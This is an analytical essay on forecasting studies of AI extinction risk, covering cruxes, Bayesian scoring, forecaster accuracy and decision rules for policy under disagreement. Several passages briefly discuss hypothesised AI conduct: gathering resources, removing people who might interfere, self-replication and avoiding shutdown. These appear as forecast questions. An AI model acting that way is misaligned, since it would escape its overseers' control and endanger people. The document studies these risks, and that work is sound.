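The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on a forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which both had to summarise the other's view. The sceptics also read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency.

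| | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Median concerned participant | 25% | 20% |
| Median sceptic | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Gap in percentage points | 24.9 | 19.9 |
| Log-odds gap | 8.4 bits | 7.7 bits |

Conversation probably caused only part of this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of the language model GPT-4, which they could have learned from the news. Another had found that the record of other human species dying out after the arrival of ours was less bleak than expected. Five sceptics raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. The sceptics' average estimate fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, although their median rose.

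Some of the sceptics' very small estimates were also rather loosely held. One sceptic saw a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their estimate, and thought the change would almost certainly be upwards. A coherent person cannot expect her credence to rise on average, so this sceptic sensibly multiplied the estimate by ten. Later the same person multiplied it by ten again, "with frankly very little in the way of logic". The two changes together came to 6.6 bits. Another sceptic worked through a series of questions based on Carlsmith's premises and got about a hundredth of their direct estimate of 0.2%. They explained that they had been hedging upwards, and lowered the direct estimate to 0.1%.

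### Whether the two sides understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement: that the sides had not understood each other, that they expected different things by 2030, that they expected different things in the longer term, or that their general outlooks differed.

To test whether the two sides misunderstood each other, the researchers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The concerned participants correctly reported that sceptics think many things would have to go wrong at once, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical. The sceptics correctly reported that concerned people see rapid progress, no known way to control the result, and companies with reasons to be careless. The report's summary calls this moderate evidence against misunderstanding, while its conclusion calls it strong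 evidence. "Moderate" seems right, because someone can repeat an argument without having thought it through, and some participants still complained that the other side had misunderstood them. Only the sceptics were given the extra reading and expert sessions, so the study is a better test of whether they were missing the concerned side's case than of whether the concerned side was missing theirs.

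One concerned participant noticed that sceptics multiplied the probabilities of the steps that lead to extinction and got a low probability of extinction, while concerned people did the same with the steps that lead to survival and got a low probability of survival. Soares had made the same point about Carlsmith's argument. Each side could have tested its estimate by trying the other's calculation.

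### A wider set of outcomes and a later deadline

The two groups nearly agreed on the wider question, which covered the next thousand years and added outcomes such as the loss of half the population. Both groups also forecast the same outcomes by 2100, so it is possible to estimate separately how much adding outcomes and extending the deadline each narrow the gap.

| Event | Median concerned participant | Median sceptic | Gap |
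|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 25% | 0.1% | 8.4 bits |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 5.5 bits |
| Any of the wider set of bad outcomes by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 2.7 bits |
| Any of the wider set within a thousand years | 40% | 30% | 0.6 bits |

Widening the range of outcomes while keeping the deadline at 2100 reduces the gap by 5.7 bits, and moving the deadline reduces it by another 2.1. The sceptics thought it fairly likely that AI would do great harm at some point, and several of them regarded even a 1% risk of extinction as high. But they found it hard to believe that AI would kill nearly everyone within 77 years.

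Both groups thought people would probably build powerful AI, which the study defined as AI that outperforms people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant areas. The median concerned participant gave this an 88% chance by 2100, and the median sceptic gave it 90%. But the groups disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still need people, slow progress in robotics and delays in putting AI to use. They also gave a 20% chance that people would build powerful AI but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

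The groups were furthest apart on what powerful AI would try to do. The median concerned participant gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100, while the median sceptic gave about 0.02%. Concerned participants argued that almost any ambitious goal gives an AI system a reason to gather resources and remove people who might interfere. Sceptics accepted this was possible but saw no reason to think such goals were much more likely than the many harmless ones.

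### Different ideas of good evidence

Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Sceptics applied the word to the claim that AI would wipe out a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, and the concerned group to the claim that humans would go on living safely alongside something more intelligent than themselves. In Bayesian terms, calling a claim extraordinary means giving it a low prior, so agreeing on the principle did not settle their disagreement about priors.

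The concerned participants and the sceptics also trusted different people. The institute asked how participants would react if three of five named researchers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, halved their own estimates of the risk by 2030. The median concerned participant would lower their estimate to 6%, and the median sceptic would not change theirs. Sceptics would learn most from a rise in the superforecasters' median to 5% or more, which would take the median sceptic to 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants would take a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of important new evidence than that they simply meant to follow their friends. Even so, the median sceptic gave the alignment researchers' opinion a Bayes factor of 1, and no amount of discussion with those researchers would change the credence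 of someone who treats their views this way.

### How the study scored cruxes

A crux is a question whose answer can be checked and would change someone's credence in catastrophe. Participants and organisers suggested about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all with answers due by 2030. Participants forecast 33 of them in about ten minutes each and four in about an hour each. For each crux K, they gave the probability that K would happen and the probability of catastrophe (C) if it did. The organisers then calculated the probability of catastrophe if K did not happen, assuming each participant's probabilities were coherent.

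To score a crux for one person, they calculated how much she should expect to learn from it:

value of information = P(K) × D(P(C | K), P(C)) + P(not K) × D(P(C | not K), P(C)),

where

D(p, q) = p log(p / q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p) / (1 − q)).

D(p, q) is the expected improvement in logarithmic score from replacing q with p when p is the right probability. The study divides the result by the value of a perfect crux, which would reveal for certain whether a catastrophe will happen.

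The report illustrates the score with a concerned participant at 25% who finds a crux with a 20% chance of happening. Her credence would fall to 6.2% if it happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. The large drop is unlikely and she will probably move up by only about five points, so the crux scores only about 5% of what a perfect one would. A sceptic at 1%, also with a crux at 20%, would go to 3.37% if it happened and 0.41% if it didn't, which scores nearly 10%. These scores match the typical participant's best crux. Even after weeks of searching, most participants had found no single question whose answer they expected to change their forecast for 2100 by much.

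A separate score, the value of discrimination, measures how much closer a crux should bring two people. The study measures the disagreement between credences p and q as D(p, q) + D(q, p), which simplifies to

(p − q) × (log-odds of p − log-odds of q).

Disagreement is the gap between two people's probabilities multiplied by the gap between their log-odds. For 25% and 0.1%, it is 0.249 × 8.4 = 2.1 bits. A crux's score is the present disagreement minus the average disagreement after the crux is settled. To calculate that average, the study pools the two people's probabilities for the crux by taking the geometric mean of their odds.

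### Why people must disagree about the crux itself

The two people in the report's illustration had different cruxes. Suppose instead that a single event had both effects and that each person gave it a 20% chance.

| | If it happens (20%) | If it doesn't (80%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 6.2% | 29.7% | 25% |
| Sceptical | 3.37% | 0.41% | 1% |
| Gap in percentage points | 2.8 | 29.3 | 24 |

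The forecasters will almost agree if the event happens, but it probably won't, and then they will be further apart than they are now. The average gap across the two outcomes is 24 points, the same as the current gap.

This is true of any crux to which both people give the same probability. Let a be her credence in catastrophe, which becomes a₁ if the crux happens and a₀ if it doesn't, and let b, b₁ and b₀ be his. If both give the crux the probability k, coherence requires

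a = k × a₁ + (1 − k) × a₀ and b = k × b₁ + (1 − k) × b₀.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

a − b = k × (a₁ − b₁) + (1 − k) × (a₀ − b₀).

The right side is the average future gap, so they cannot expect the gap to shrink. If one outcome of the crux would make him the more worried of the two, one term on the right is negative, and the average size of the future gap is larger than the present gap.

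The expected gap can shrink only if they give the crux different probabilities. Suppose she gives it k and he gives it m, and she remains the more worried one whatever happens. Then

- by her probabilities, the gap should narrow by (k − m) × (b₁ − b₀)
- by his, it should narrow by (k − m) × (a₁ − a₀).

Each forecaster expects the gap to narrow by their disagreement about the crux's probability multiplied by the difference the crux would make to the other's forecast. The $100 million precursor discussed earlier is the ideal case. The two forecasters disagreed about its probability by 83 points, and it made a difference of 30 points to each forecast, so the expected narrowing is 0.83 × 30, or 24.9 points, which is the whole gap.

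The same rule applies to the study's own measure. Because it is convex, if two people give a crux the same probability, their average later disagreement is never below their present disagreement. In the table above, it would rise from 1.2 to 1.6 bits. The log-odds gap by itself, however, can fall on average. If the crux moved the concerned forecaster to 6.2% or 29.7% and left the sceptical one at 0.1%, their average gap would fall from 8.4 to 8.2 bits.

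### Why the best crux would close only 5% of the gap

The crux that most reduced disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Some version of this question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one concerned participant and one sceptic.

For the pair in the middle of the ranking, whom the report calls Yael and Blake, resolving the crux would remove 5.35% of their disagreement. Yael, who is concerned, puts the probability of catastrophe at 22.9%. Her estimate would rise to 30.5% if METR made the finding and fall to 19.4% if it didn't. Blake, who is sceptical, puts the probability at 0.20%, and his estimate would move to 0.22% or 0.196%. The gap they should expect afterwards depends on whose probability for the crux one uses.

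| Probability of the crux | Expected gap | Narrowing |
|---|---|---|
| Yael's, 31.5% | 22.7 points | Almost none |
| Pooled, 22.2% | 21.7 points | 1.0 point |
| Blake's, 15% | 20.9 points | 1.8 points |

Yael expects no narrowing because Blake would hardly move either way. Blake expects some because he thinks METR will probably not make the finding, and Yael will then become less worried. The study's pooled probability is lower than Yael's own, so its calculation gives more weight than she does to the outcome that would reassure her. This is how the study can report a positive score without contradicting the derivation. (The report gives the expected gap as 21.48 points, apparently by taking 5.35% off the gap in points. Weighting the two outcomes directly gives 21.7.)

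The groups disagreed strongly about the METR question, with a median probability of 25% among the concerned and 1% among the sceptics. The effect was still small because neither side would change its view of catastrophe much. The median sceptic would put the probability of catastrophe at 1% after the finding and 0.1% without it, a difference of 0.9 points. For the median concerned participant, the difference is about 2 points. Multiplying these differences by the 24-point gap on the METR question gives an expected narrowing of about 0.2 points using the sceptics' figure, or 0.5 using the concerned group's. These estimates are rough because the medians come from different people.

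Coherence also limits how much sceptics can expect to change their forecasts. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% cannot coherently see more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1% or above, because her average future credence would then exceed 0.1%. Whatever happens by 2030, seventy years will remain before the 2100 deadline.

The same formula explains why some cruxes should increase disagreement. Riley, a concerned participant at 30%, would drop to 15% if the alignment researchers became less worried, and gave that a 20% chance. Claire, a sceptic, gave it a 1% chance and would not change their own forecast if it happened. By Claire's probabilities, the researchers will almost certainly not become less worried, and Riley will move up to about 34%. On the study's measure, Riley and Claire should expect their disagreement to grow by about a tenth.

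Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that people who disagree a lot probably can't have a very good crux, because otherwise they would already disagree less. That holds when they agree on how the crux will probably turn out, but they could disagree about the crux as much as about the catastrophe. In the researchers' hypothetical example, one person gives explosive economic growth by 2030 a 1% chance and another gives it 44%, and both would put extinction at 90% if it happened. Learning whether it happened would remove 99% of their disagreement. Participants didn't find a question like that. They also never forecast several cruxes together, so nobody knows whether ten cruxes that would each close 5% of the gap would together close half of it or mostly overlap.

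### How accurate the forecasts have been

By mid-2025, 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions had known answers. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute compared these answers with the forecasts. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did much better than educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend.

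Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more than experts did. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
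| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Each time, the experts' probability was between two and four times the superforecasters'. If these were four independent tests, someone unsure which group to trust about AI progress should multiply the odds in favour of the experts by about 65. But the same advances in language models probably led to all four results. If the results count as a single test, the factor is between two and four.

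Experts did worse than superforecasters on green technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, and experts did so by more. Experts expected faster change than superforecasters did in both AI and green technology, but this made them more accurate only on AI. Part of their advantage on AI may therefore come from a tendency to expect fast progress in their own field.

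The institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' short-range accuracy and how worried they were about long-term risks. This is only weak evidence that accuracy is irrelevant, because only a few of the 38 questions were about AI, and many concerned rare events or quantities that change slowly. But forecasters' accuracy so far gives no grounds for choosing between 25% and 0.1%, or for concluding that the superforecasters' estimates of extinction are too low as well. Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on existential risk is slow and that good substitutes for the long-run outcome are hard to find.

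The participants in the 2023 study had also said in advance that results like these would hardly change their forecasts. If an AI system solved one of several famous open problems in mathematics by 2030, the median sceptic would raise their forecast from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant would become slightly less worried. Both groups already expected powerful AI by 2100, and faster progress doesn't show what such AI would do. Still, a sceptic who argued that 2100 is too soon for dangerous AI should now be somewhat more worried, while one who relied on the difficulty of killing everyone has less reason to change.

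More questions will resolve in 2030, though some can provide strong evidence for only one side. For example, the tournament asked forecasters whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by a factor of 9. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.09 (0.99 / 0.91).

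### Which explanations the studies can separate

If the groups had disagreed mainly because one side knew things the other didn't, eight weeks of sharing information should have closed much of the gap. The gap narrowed by only 0.7 of 8.4 bits, and some of that came from the news. This is strong evidence against the idea that sceptics had simply not heard the arguments. The study is less informative about knowledge that people can't easily write down, such as a feel for how AI systems behave or how governments respond to a crisis. It also had no comparison group of similar people who forecast over the same period without talking to the other side, so it can't separate the effect of conversation from the effect of events.

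The conditional forecasts are direct evidence that people assign different Bayes factors to the same event. The METR finding would take the median sceptic from 0.1% to 1%, a factor of about 10, but leave the median concerned participant at 25%, a factor of 1. Some concerned participants would be more alarmed because dangerous AI had arrived early, while others would be relieved that testers had caught it. Ten of the 22 participants thought catastrophe would be more likely if world economic output grew by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, eight thought it would be less likely, and four thought the growth would make no difference.

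These Bayes factors may be unreliable. When concerned participants spent ten minutes on whether AI would cause two disasters of increasing size by 2030, their median probability of catastrophe, assuming it did, was 37%. When they spent an hour on almost the same question, it was 17%. Few of them expected new AI policies to change their minds much, but three lowered their estimates during the project for policy-related reasons. Two people may also picture very different events when they imagine an AI system "avoiding shutdown". One may think of a program resisting a powerful government and the other of a technicality in a test. They could then state different Bayes factors but react identically to the actual event.

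The remaining difference looks like a difference in initial priors, but neither study could measure those, because participants arrived with decades of experience and their starting estimates already included how they had reacted to it. The study can show only that the disagreement persists after a good deal of shared argument, and that it would persist if any one of the cruxes were resolved. If METR did make its finding, for example, the medians of 25% and 1% would still be 5 bits apart.

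Causes unrelated to evidence are the hardest to rule out. The two groups came from different professional communities, and each trusted its own. The organisers noticed that sceptics were more likely to meet deadlines and spent longer on each question, and some early readers guessed that concerned participants were more open to new experiences. Nobody measured these traits or assigned people to communities at random, so the study cannot show whether temperament or social pressure shaped anyone's estimate. Either could also act through the other explanations, for instance by making a person quicker to accept a theoretical argument. Its effect would then appear in the data as a difference in Bayes factors.

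## Acting on a range of probabilities instead of one number

The two forecasters disagreed nearly as much after eight weeks of argument as before, and a government that has to decide about AI can't wait for them to agree. It could pool their probabilities, but the result would depend on the formula it used. It could also stop asking for a single number. Some critics want governments to ignore these probabilities altogether. Others would keep a whole range, or report separately how much evidence there is and how much is unknown.

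### The case against using these probabilities in policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that no estimate of the probability of extinction from AI is based on a validated method. They reissued the essay in October 2026 because they thought the newer estimates were no more rigorous.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government that restricts what people may do, unlike someone betting on a horse, should have a reason it can explain to them. Insurers have the accident records of similar drivers, and astronomers can use physics to help estimate the risk from asteroids. A forecaster of AI extinction has neither similar cases nor a tested theory, and can only appeal to a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a record makes a forecast of extinction credible, since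 few people would believe an excellent election forecaster who announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that you can't tell from a track record whether a forecaster exaggerates very small risks. Suppose one forecaster always states the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. They answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take on the order of a hundred million questions to show reliably that the first is better using the logarithmic score, and a trillion using the Brier score. If both forecasters answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough, because their scores would differ only on events with a true probability below 1%. But the 2022 tournament had 172 questions, so the objection still holds in practice.

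Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasts of AI's test results or its effects on jobs, which people can check. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and adopt policies that would do some good even if the risk of extinction is negligible.

*We're all going to die?*, an essay on AI and international relations, accepts percentages for AI catastrophe as statements of personal confidence, but warns that treating them like lottery odds creates "an illusion of precision". In The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), the philosopher Carissa Véliz says the estimates vary widely because the forecasters are "clueless". Harford points out that even an accurate number may not help. He describes a maker of mainframe computers that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't ask whether customers would want that power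 in mainframes or in laptops. Similarly, a government could know the exact probability of an AI catastrophe without knowing which kind to prepare for.

### Whether a decision already implies a number

The usual reply is that governments weigh the risk whether or not they write down a number. Suppose a precaution would certainly prevent a catastrophe and cost 1% as much as the damage. A government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the probability of catastrophe were below 1%. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a response to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus, argues that stating probabilities can help policymakers and lets people track who forecasts AI progress accurately. Even Véliz thinks the superforecasters' low estimates are probably closer to the truth than the high ones, which is a judgement about how likely a catastrophe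 is.

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noticed a similar tension. The essay says that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but if the evidence is too poor to estimate that risk, it is unclear how anyone could know which policies increase it. The reader agreed that policies should do some good if the risk is negligible, and asked whether they should also do some good if it is high.

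Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the two sides don't have the same burden of proof, because the state has to justify restricting people but not leaving them alone. This is a claim about political legitimacy, so no probability could refute it. It is less persuasive if leaving companies alone exposes everyone else to a danger they never accepted.

The reply about implied weights also doesn't show that a person's credence is, or should be, one exact probability, even if every decision implies some weight on the risk. Rejecting the precaution shows only that the government acts as if the probability were somewhere below 1%. Looking at many decisions would narrow this range, but a real government's decisions may not fit any single number.

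### Keeping the whole range from 0.1% to 25%

An imprecise credence represents a belief with a set of probabilities. An official who has heard both forecasters and can't choose between them might adopt the whole range from 0.1% to 25%. Each number in the range comes from a precise and coherent probability function. When she learns something, she conditionalises every function on it, and the results form her new credence.

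Learning doesn't have to narrow the range. Like the two forecasters, its two ends stay 8.4 bits apart if every member assigns the evidence the same Bayes factor, and they can move further apart if the Bayes factors differ. The range shrinks to one number only if every member assigns the same probability to catastrophe given what has happened, as they might with the $100 million precursor.

Someone who tries to start with no opinion at all can't learn from evidence. Suppose her range of priors includes every number strictly between 0 and 1, and she receives evidence with a Bayes factor of 1,000. The prior of 0.1% rises to about 50%, but the prior of 0.0001% rises to about 0.1% and takes its place. Every other number in the range is replaced in the same way, so the range doesn't change. To learn, she must exclude some priors at the start, and she needs a reason for excluding those in particular.

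The official's range can also widen no matter what she learns, which philosophers call dilation. The earlier coin toss, which split two people who agreed, can also do this to one person with a range. Before the toss, every member of her range gives exactly 50% to "either there will be a catastrophe and the coin lands heads, or there won't be one and it lands tails". If the coin lands heads, her credence in this statement becomes 0.1% to 25%, and if it lands tails, 75% to 99.9%. She knows in advance that her precise 50% will turn into a range 24.9 points wide. Each member has updated correctly, yet it seems strange that a coin toss irrelevant to catastrophe must leave her with a vaguer opinion. A defender of ranges can answer that the 50% reflected only what she knew about the coin, and that after the toss the statement depends entirely on whether there will be a catastrophe, which she knows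 little about.

### Choosing a policy with a range

The official still has to act. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units. Strict regulation would prevent it at a cost of 50, and light regulation would halve the risk at a cost of 10. The table shows the expected loss, including the cost of regulation.

| Policy | Expected loss at 0.1% | Expected loss at 25% | Best if the credence is |
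|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 1 | 250 | Below 2% |
| Light regulation | 10.5 | 135 | Between 2% and 8% |
| Strict regulation | 50 | 50 | Above 8% |

One decision rule is to judge each policy by the committee member who expects the largest loss from it. Those losses are 250, 135 and 50, so the official chooses strict regulation, just as the concerned forecaster would. The sceptic's 0.1% has no influence on her choice. The result therefore depends heavily on who is on the committee. With a highest credence of 25%, she would accept a loss of up to 250 units from strict regulation if the only alternative were to do nothing. If she added Yampolskiy, whose credence is 99.99%, she would accept a loss of up to 999.9.

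The worst-case rule doesn't always favour restrictions. Suppose one member thinks that strict regulation has a 30% chance of causing an equally bad catastrophe, perhaps by leaving the field to a reckless developer. The worst case for strict regulation is then 50 + 300 = 350, and the official would choose light regulation.

Another rule permits any option that is best under at least one probability in the set. All three policies pass, so the rule doesn't narrow the official's choice. If the set contains only the two forecasters' numbers and nothing in between, the rule forbids light regulation, the obvious compromise, because neither forecaster considers it the best policy.

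This rule can also lead to a guaranteed loss. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if there is a catastrophe. Buying it for $20 is the best choice at a credence of 25%, and selling it for $5 is the best choice at 0.1%, so the rule permits both. If the official buys the ticket and then sells it, she loses $15 whatever happens. She can avoid this by judging the two trades together, since the pair is not the best choice at any credence in the range, but then she must let her earlier choices limit her later ones. Two officials with the same range could also follow different rules, so sharing a range doesn't guarantee that people will act alike.

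### Lohn's Belief and Plausibility

A range shows that the official is unsure, but not whether she has weighed a lot of conflicting evidence or has hardly any. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends measuring this difference directly. The paper draws on Dempster–Shafer theory, developed in the 1960s and 1970s. Belief, in Lohn's technical sense, is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it.

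In Lohn's example, someone has seen only three sides of a six-sided die. One has a star and two are blank. She knows that at least one of the six sides has a star, so her Belief that a star will come up is 1/6. She also knows that two sides don't have one, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. If someone asks her for a probability, she might say 1/3, because one of the three sides she has seen has a star.

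Lohn records this as a triplet of the evidence for the claim (C), the evidence against it (N) and the remaining ignorance (I), which add up to 1. For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is C, Plausibility is 1 − N, and he calculates the probability as C / (C + N).

| Triplet | Belief | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 25% | 99.7% |

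Both triplets give the concerned forecaster's probability of 25%. Someone with the first triplet has all the relevant evidence, and three-quarters of it counts against a catastrophe. Someone with the second knows almost nothing and has ruled almost nothing out. This second person could honestly answer 0.1% if asked how strong the evidence for a catastrophe is, and 25% if asked how probable one is. If the sceptic was answering the first question and the concerned forecaster the second, they would not disagree.

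Lohn also shows that two people who both mean probability could give very different numbers and still agree about the evidence for catastrophe. The triplet [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] gives a probability of 0.1%, and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] gives 25%. Belief is 0.05% in both, so the two people would disagree only about how much evidence there is against catastrophe and how much remains unknown.

This is only a mathematical possibility, and it probably doesn't describe the 2023 study. Lohn infers from the participants' reasons that the concerned group would have high values for C and the sceptics high values for N, but nobody asked them for these values. He wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, and to ask separately how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. That would take little effort and could reveal any hidden agreement.

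The formula for turning a triplet into a probability is less convincing, because it leaves out I. A person with some evidence for a catastrophe and none against it might have the triplet [0.25, 0, 0.75], which the formula turns into 100%. If she divided her ignorance equally between the two outcomes instead, she would get 62.5%. The same method would raise the second triplet in the table from 25% to 50%. But dividing ignorance equally relies on the principle of indifference, so it has the same problems as that principle.

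Combining several people's triplets requires more choices. An analyst who has only the numbers 25% and 0.1% must first decide whether the remaining 75% and 99.9% represent evidence against a catastrophe or ignorance, and then choose a rule for combining the assessments. Dempster's rule and Yager's rule both multiply the two people's assessments, but they differ in how they handle conflict between evidence for a catastrophe from one person and evidence against it from the other. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, while Yager's rule counts it as ignorance. Both rules assume that the two people's evidence is independent. For people who have read the same evidence, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which is based on geometric means.

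| What the remainder stands for | Rule | Combined Belief | Combined Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence against | Dempster's | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Evidence against | Yager's | 0.025% | 25.1% |
| Evidence against | Logarithmic pooling | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's | 25.1% | 100% |

The first row matches the result of multiplying the two forecasters' odds, and the third matches the geometric mean of those odds. The same two numbers can therefore lead to almost any conclusion, depending on what the analyst assumes about ignorance and independence. Dempster's rule can also produce absurd results. In an example by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis, another is 99% sure of concussion, and both give a brain tumour 1%. Because a tumour is the only diagnosis both doctors consider possible, the rule gives it 100%.

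Lohn accepts that the variety of rules and their strange results are a serious shortcoming, and that Belief and Plausibility, like probability, are attempts to "quantify the unknowable". He mainly wants people to communicate risk better. Even for that purpose, Plausibility has to be interpreted carefully, because it is high for anything that nobody has found evidence against. If nobody had looked for evidence about an alien landing, its Plausibility would be 100%.

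### When both forecasters would choose the same policy

The two forecasters can support the same policy without agreeing on a probability, provided both of their numbers lie on the same side of a threshold. Suppose a precaution costs K and would prevent a catastrophe that would cause a loss of L. To someone with credence p, the precaution has an expected benefit of p × L, so it is worth paying for if p × L > K, or

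p > K / L.

The break-even credence, K / L, is the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it averts. If this credence is below 0.1%, both forecasters should support the precaution, and if it is above 25%, both should reject it. They should disagree only if it is between those values. In the table, both forecasters value the loss at $1,000 trillion, an invented figure.

| Cost of the precaution | Break-even credence | Concerned forecaster | Sceptical forecaster |
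|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.001% | Supports | Supports |
| $20 trillion | 2% | Supports | Rejects |
| $300 trillion | 30% | Rejects | Rejects |

Few precautions would remove the whole risk. If a precaution removes only a fraction r of it, the break-even credence rises to K / (r × L). The $10 billion programme breaks even at a credence of 0.1% if it removes one hundredth of the risk, which leaves the sceptic indifferent. If it removes only one two-hundredth, the break-even credence is 0.2% and he rejects it. If a precaution increases the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on AI to do, no credence in catastrophe could justify it. People who agree on the probability of catastrophe can therefore oppose each other's policies because they disagree about what those policies would do.

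The credence in the formula also has to be the probability of catastrophe without the precaution. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gives the example of an asteroid. If everyone were sure engineers would deflect any asteroid heading for Earth, the probability of extinction by asteroid would be close to zero, but that would be no reason to stop preparing to deflect one. A comment on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* suggests that some optimistic forecasts about AI assume governments will ban or restrict it. If the sceptic gives 0.1% because he expects strict regulation, and would otherwise give 2%, his 0.1% is not an argument against that regulation.

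Some of the sceptics in the 2023 study thought that the two sides' forecasts justified the same response. Rosenberg and colleagues report that one saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity dies, since both were "too damn high". Another called 1% "a high risk", and a third described the overall risk as low at first glance but far too high given the stakes. The median sceptic's forecast for the deaths of more than 60% of humanity was 1%, so if a 1% risk is enough to justify action, the typical members of both groups gave high enough forecasts on that question. The remarks don't show what the sceptics would support if the risk were 0.1%.

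Narayanan and Kapoor see this kind of agreement as a reason for alarm. They argue that with billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk would seem to justify drastic measures such as stopping AI development, although no method supports the 1% estimate. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* makes the related complaint that almost any cost looks tolerable when weighed against extinction. If L is infinite, the break-even credence is zero, so both forecasters should accept any finite cost for any reduction in the risk, and so should someone with a credence of one in a trillion. The formula is useful only if people treat the loss as finite and also count the dangers that a precaution might create.

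Precautions that require little sacrifice avoid most of these difficulties. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) look for policies that suit two opposed views. In the AI 2027 scenario, AI rapidly surpasses humans, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to spread gradually, like earlier technologies. The policies include independent audits, transparency from developers and keeping AI from controlling critical systems by itself. Someone who expects only ordinary software failures has reason to want all three.

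### Agreement for contradictory reasons

People can also support the same policy because their beliefs contradict each other. Economists often assume the Pareto principle, under which society should prefer one option to another if everyone does. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) objects that the principle ignores people's reasons. His example is a poor country that could build a bridge to a rich neighbour. Some citizens want the traditional way of life to disappear and expect the bridge to bring a flood of foreign goods and people. The others want to preserve that way of life and expect only a little extra traffic. Everyone wants the bridge, but one group must be wrong about what it will do. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity and argues that it gives an outside funder no reason to build the bridge.

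Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) give a starker example in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*. Two gentlemen may fight a duel or call it off. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and dying at −5, so each wants to fight if he thinks his chance of winning is above 5/6, or about 83%. If each is 85% sure he will win, both prefer the duel. But their chances of winning must add up to 100%, so at least one of them is badly overconfident. If both thought their chances were even, each would expect a value of −2 from the duel and neither would fight.

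A law that requires licences for advanced AI could win support in the same way. Suppose the concerned forecaster wants AI development to slow down and the sceptical one wants it to speed up. She thinks there is an 80% chance that licences would slow the leading companies down, while he thinks there is an 80% chance that licences would speed them up by keeping out competitors. Each assigns a value of 1 to the outcome they want and −1 to the opposite outcome, and subtracts 0.1 for the paperwork.

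| Chance that licences slow development | Value of the law to her | Value of the law to him |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (her credence) | +0.5 | −0.7 |
| 50% | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 20% (his credence) | −0.7 | +0.5 |

Both support the law because each judges it by their own credence. But no single probability of a slowdown would lead both of them to support it, since she should support it only if the probability is above 55% and he should support it only if it is below 45%.

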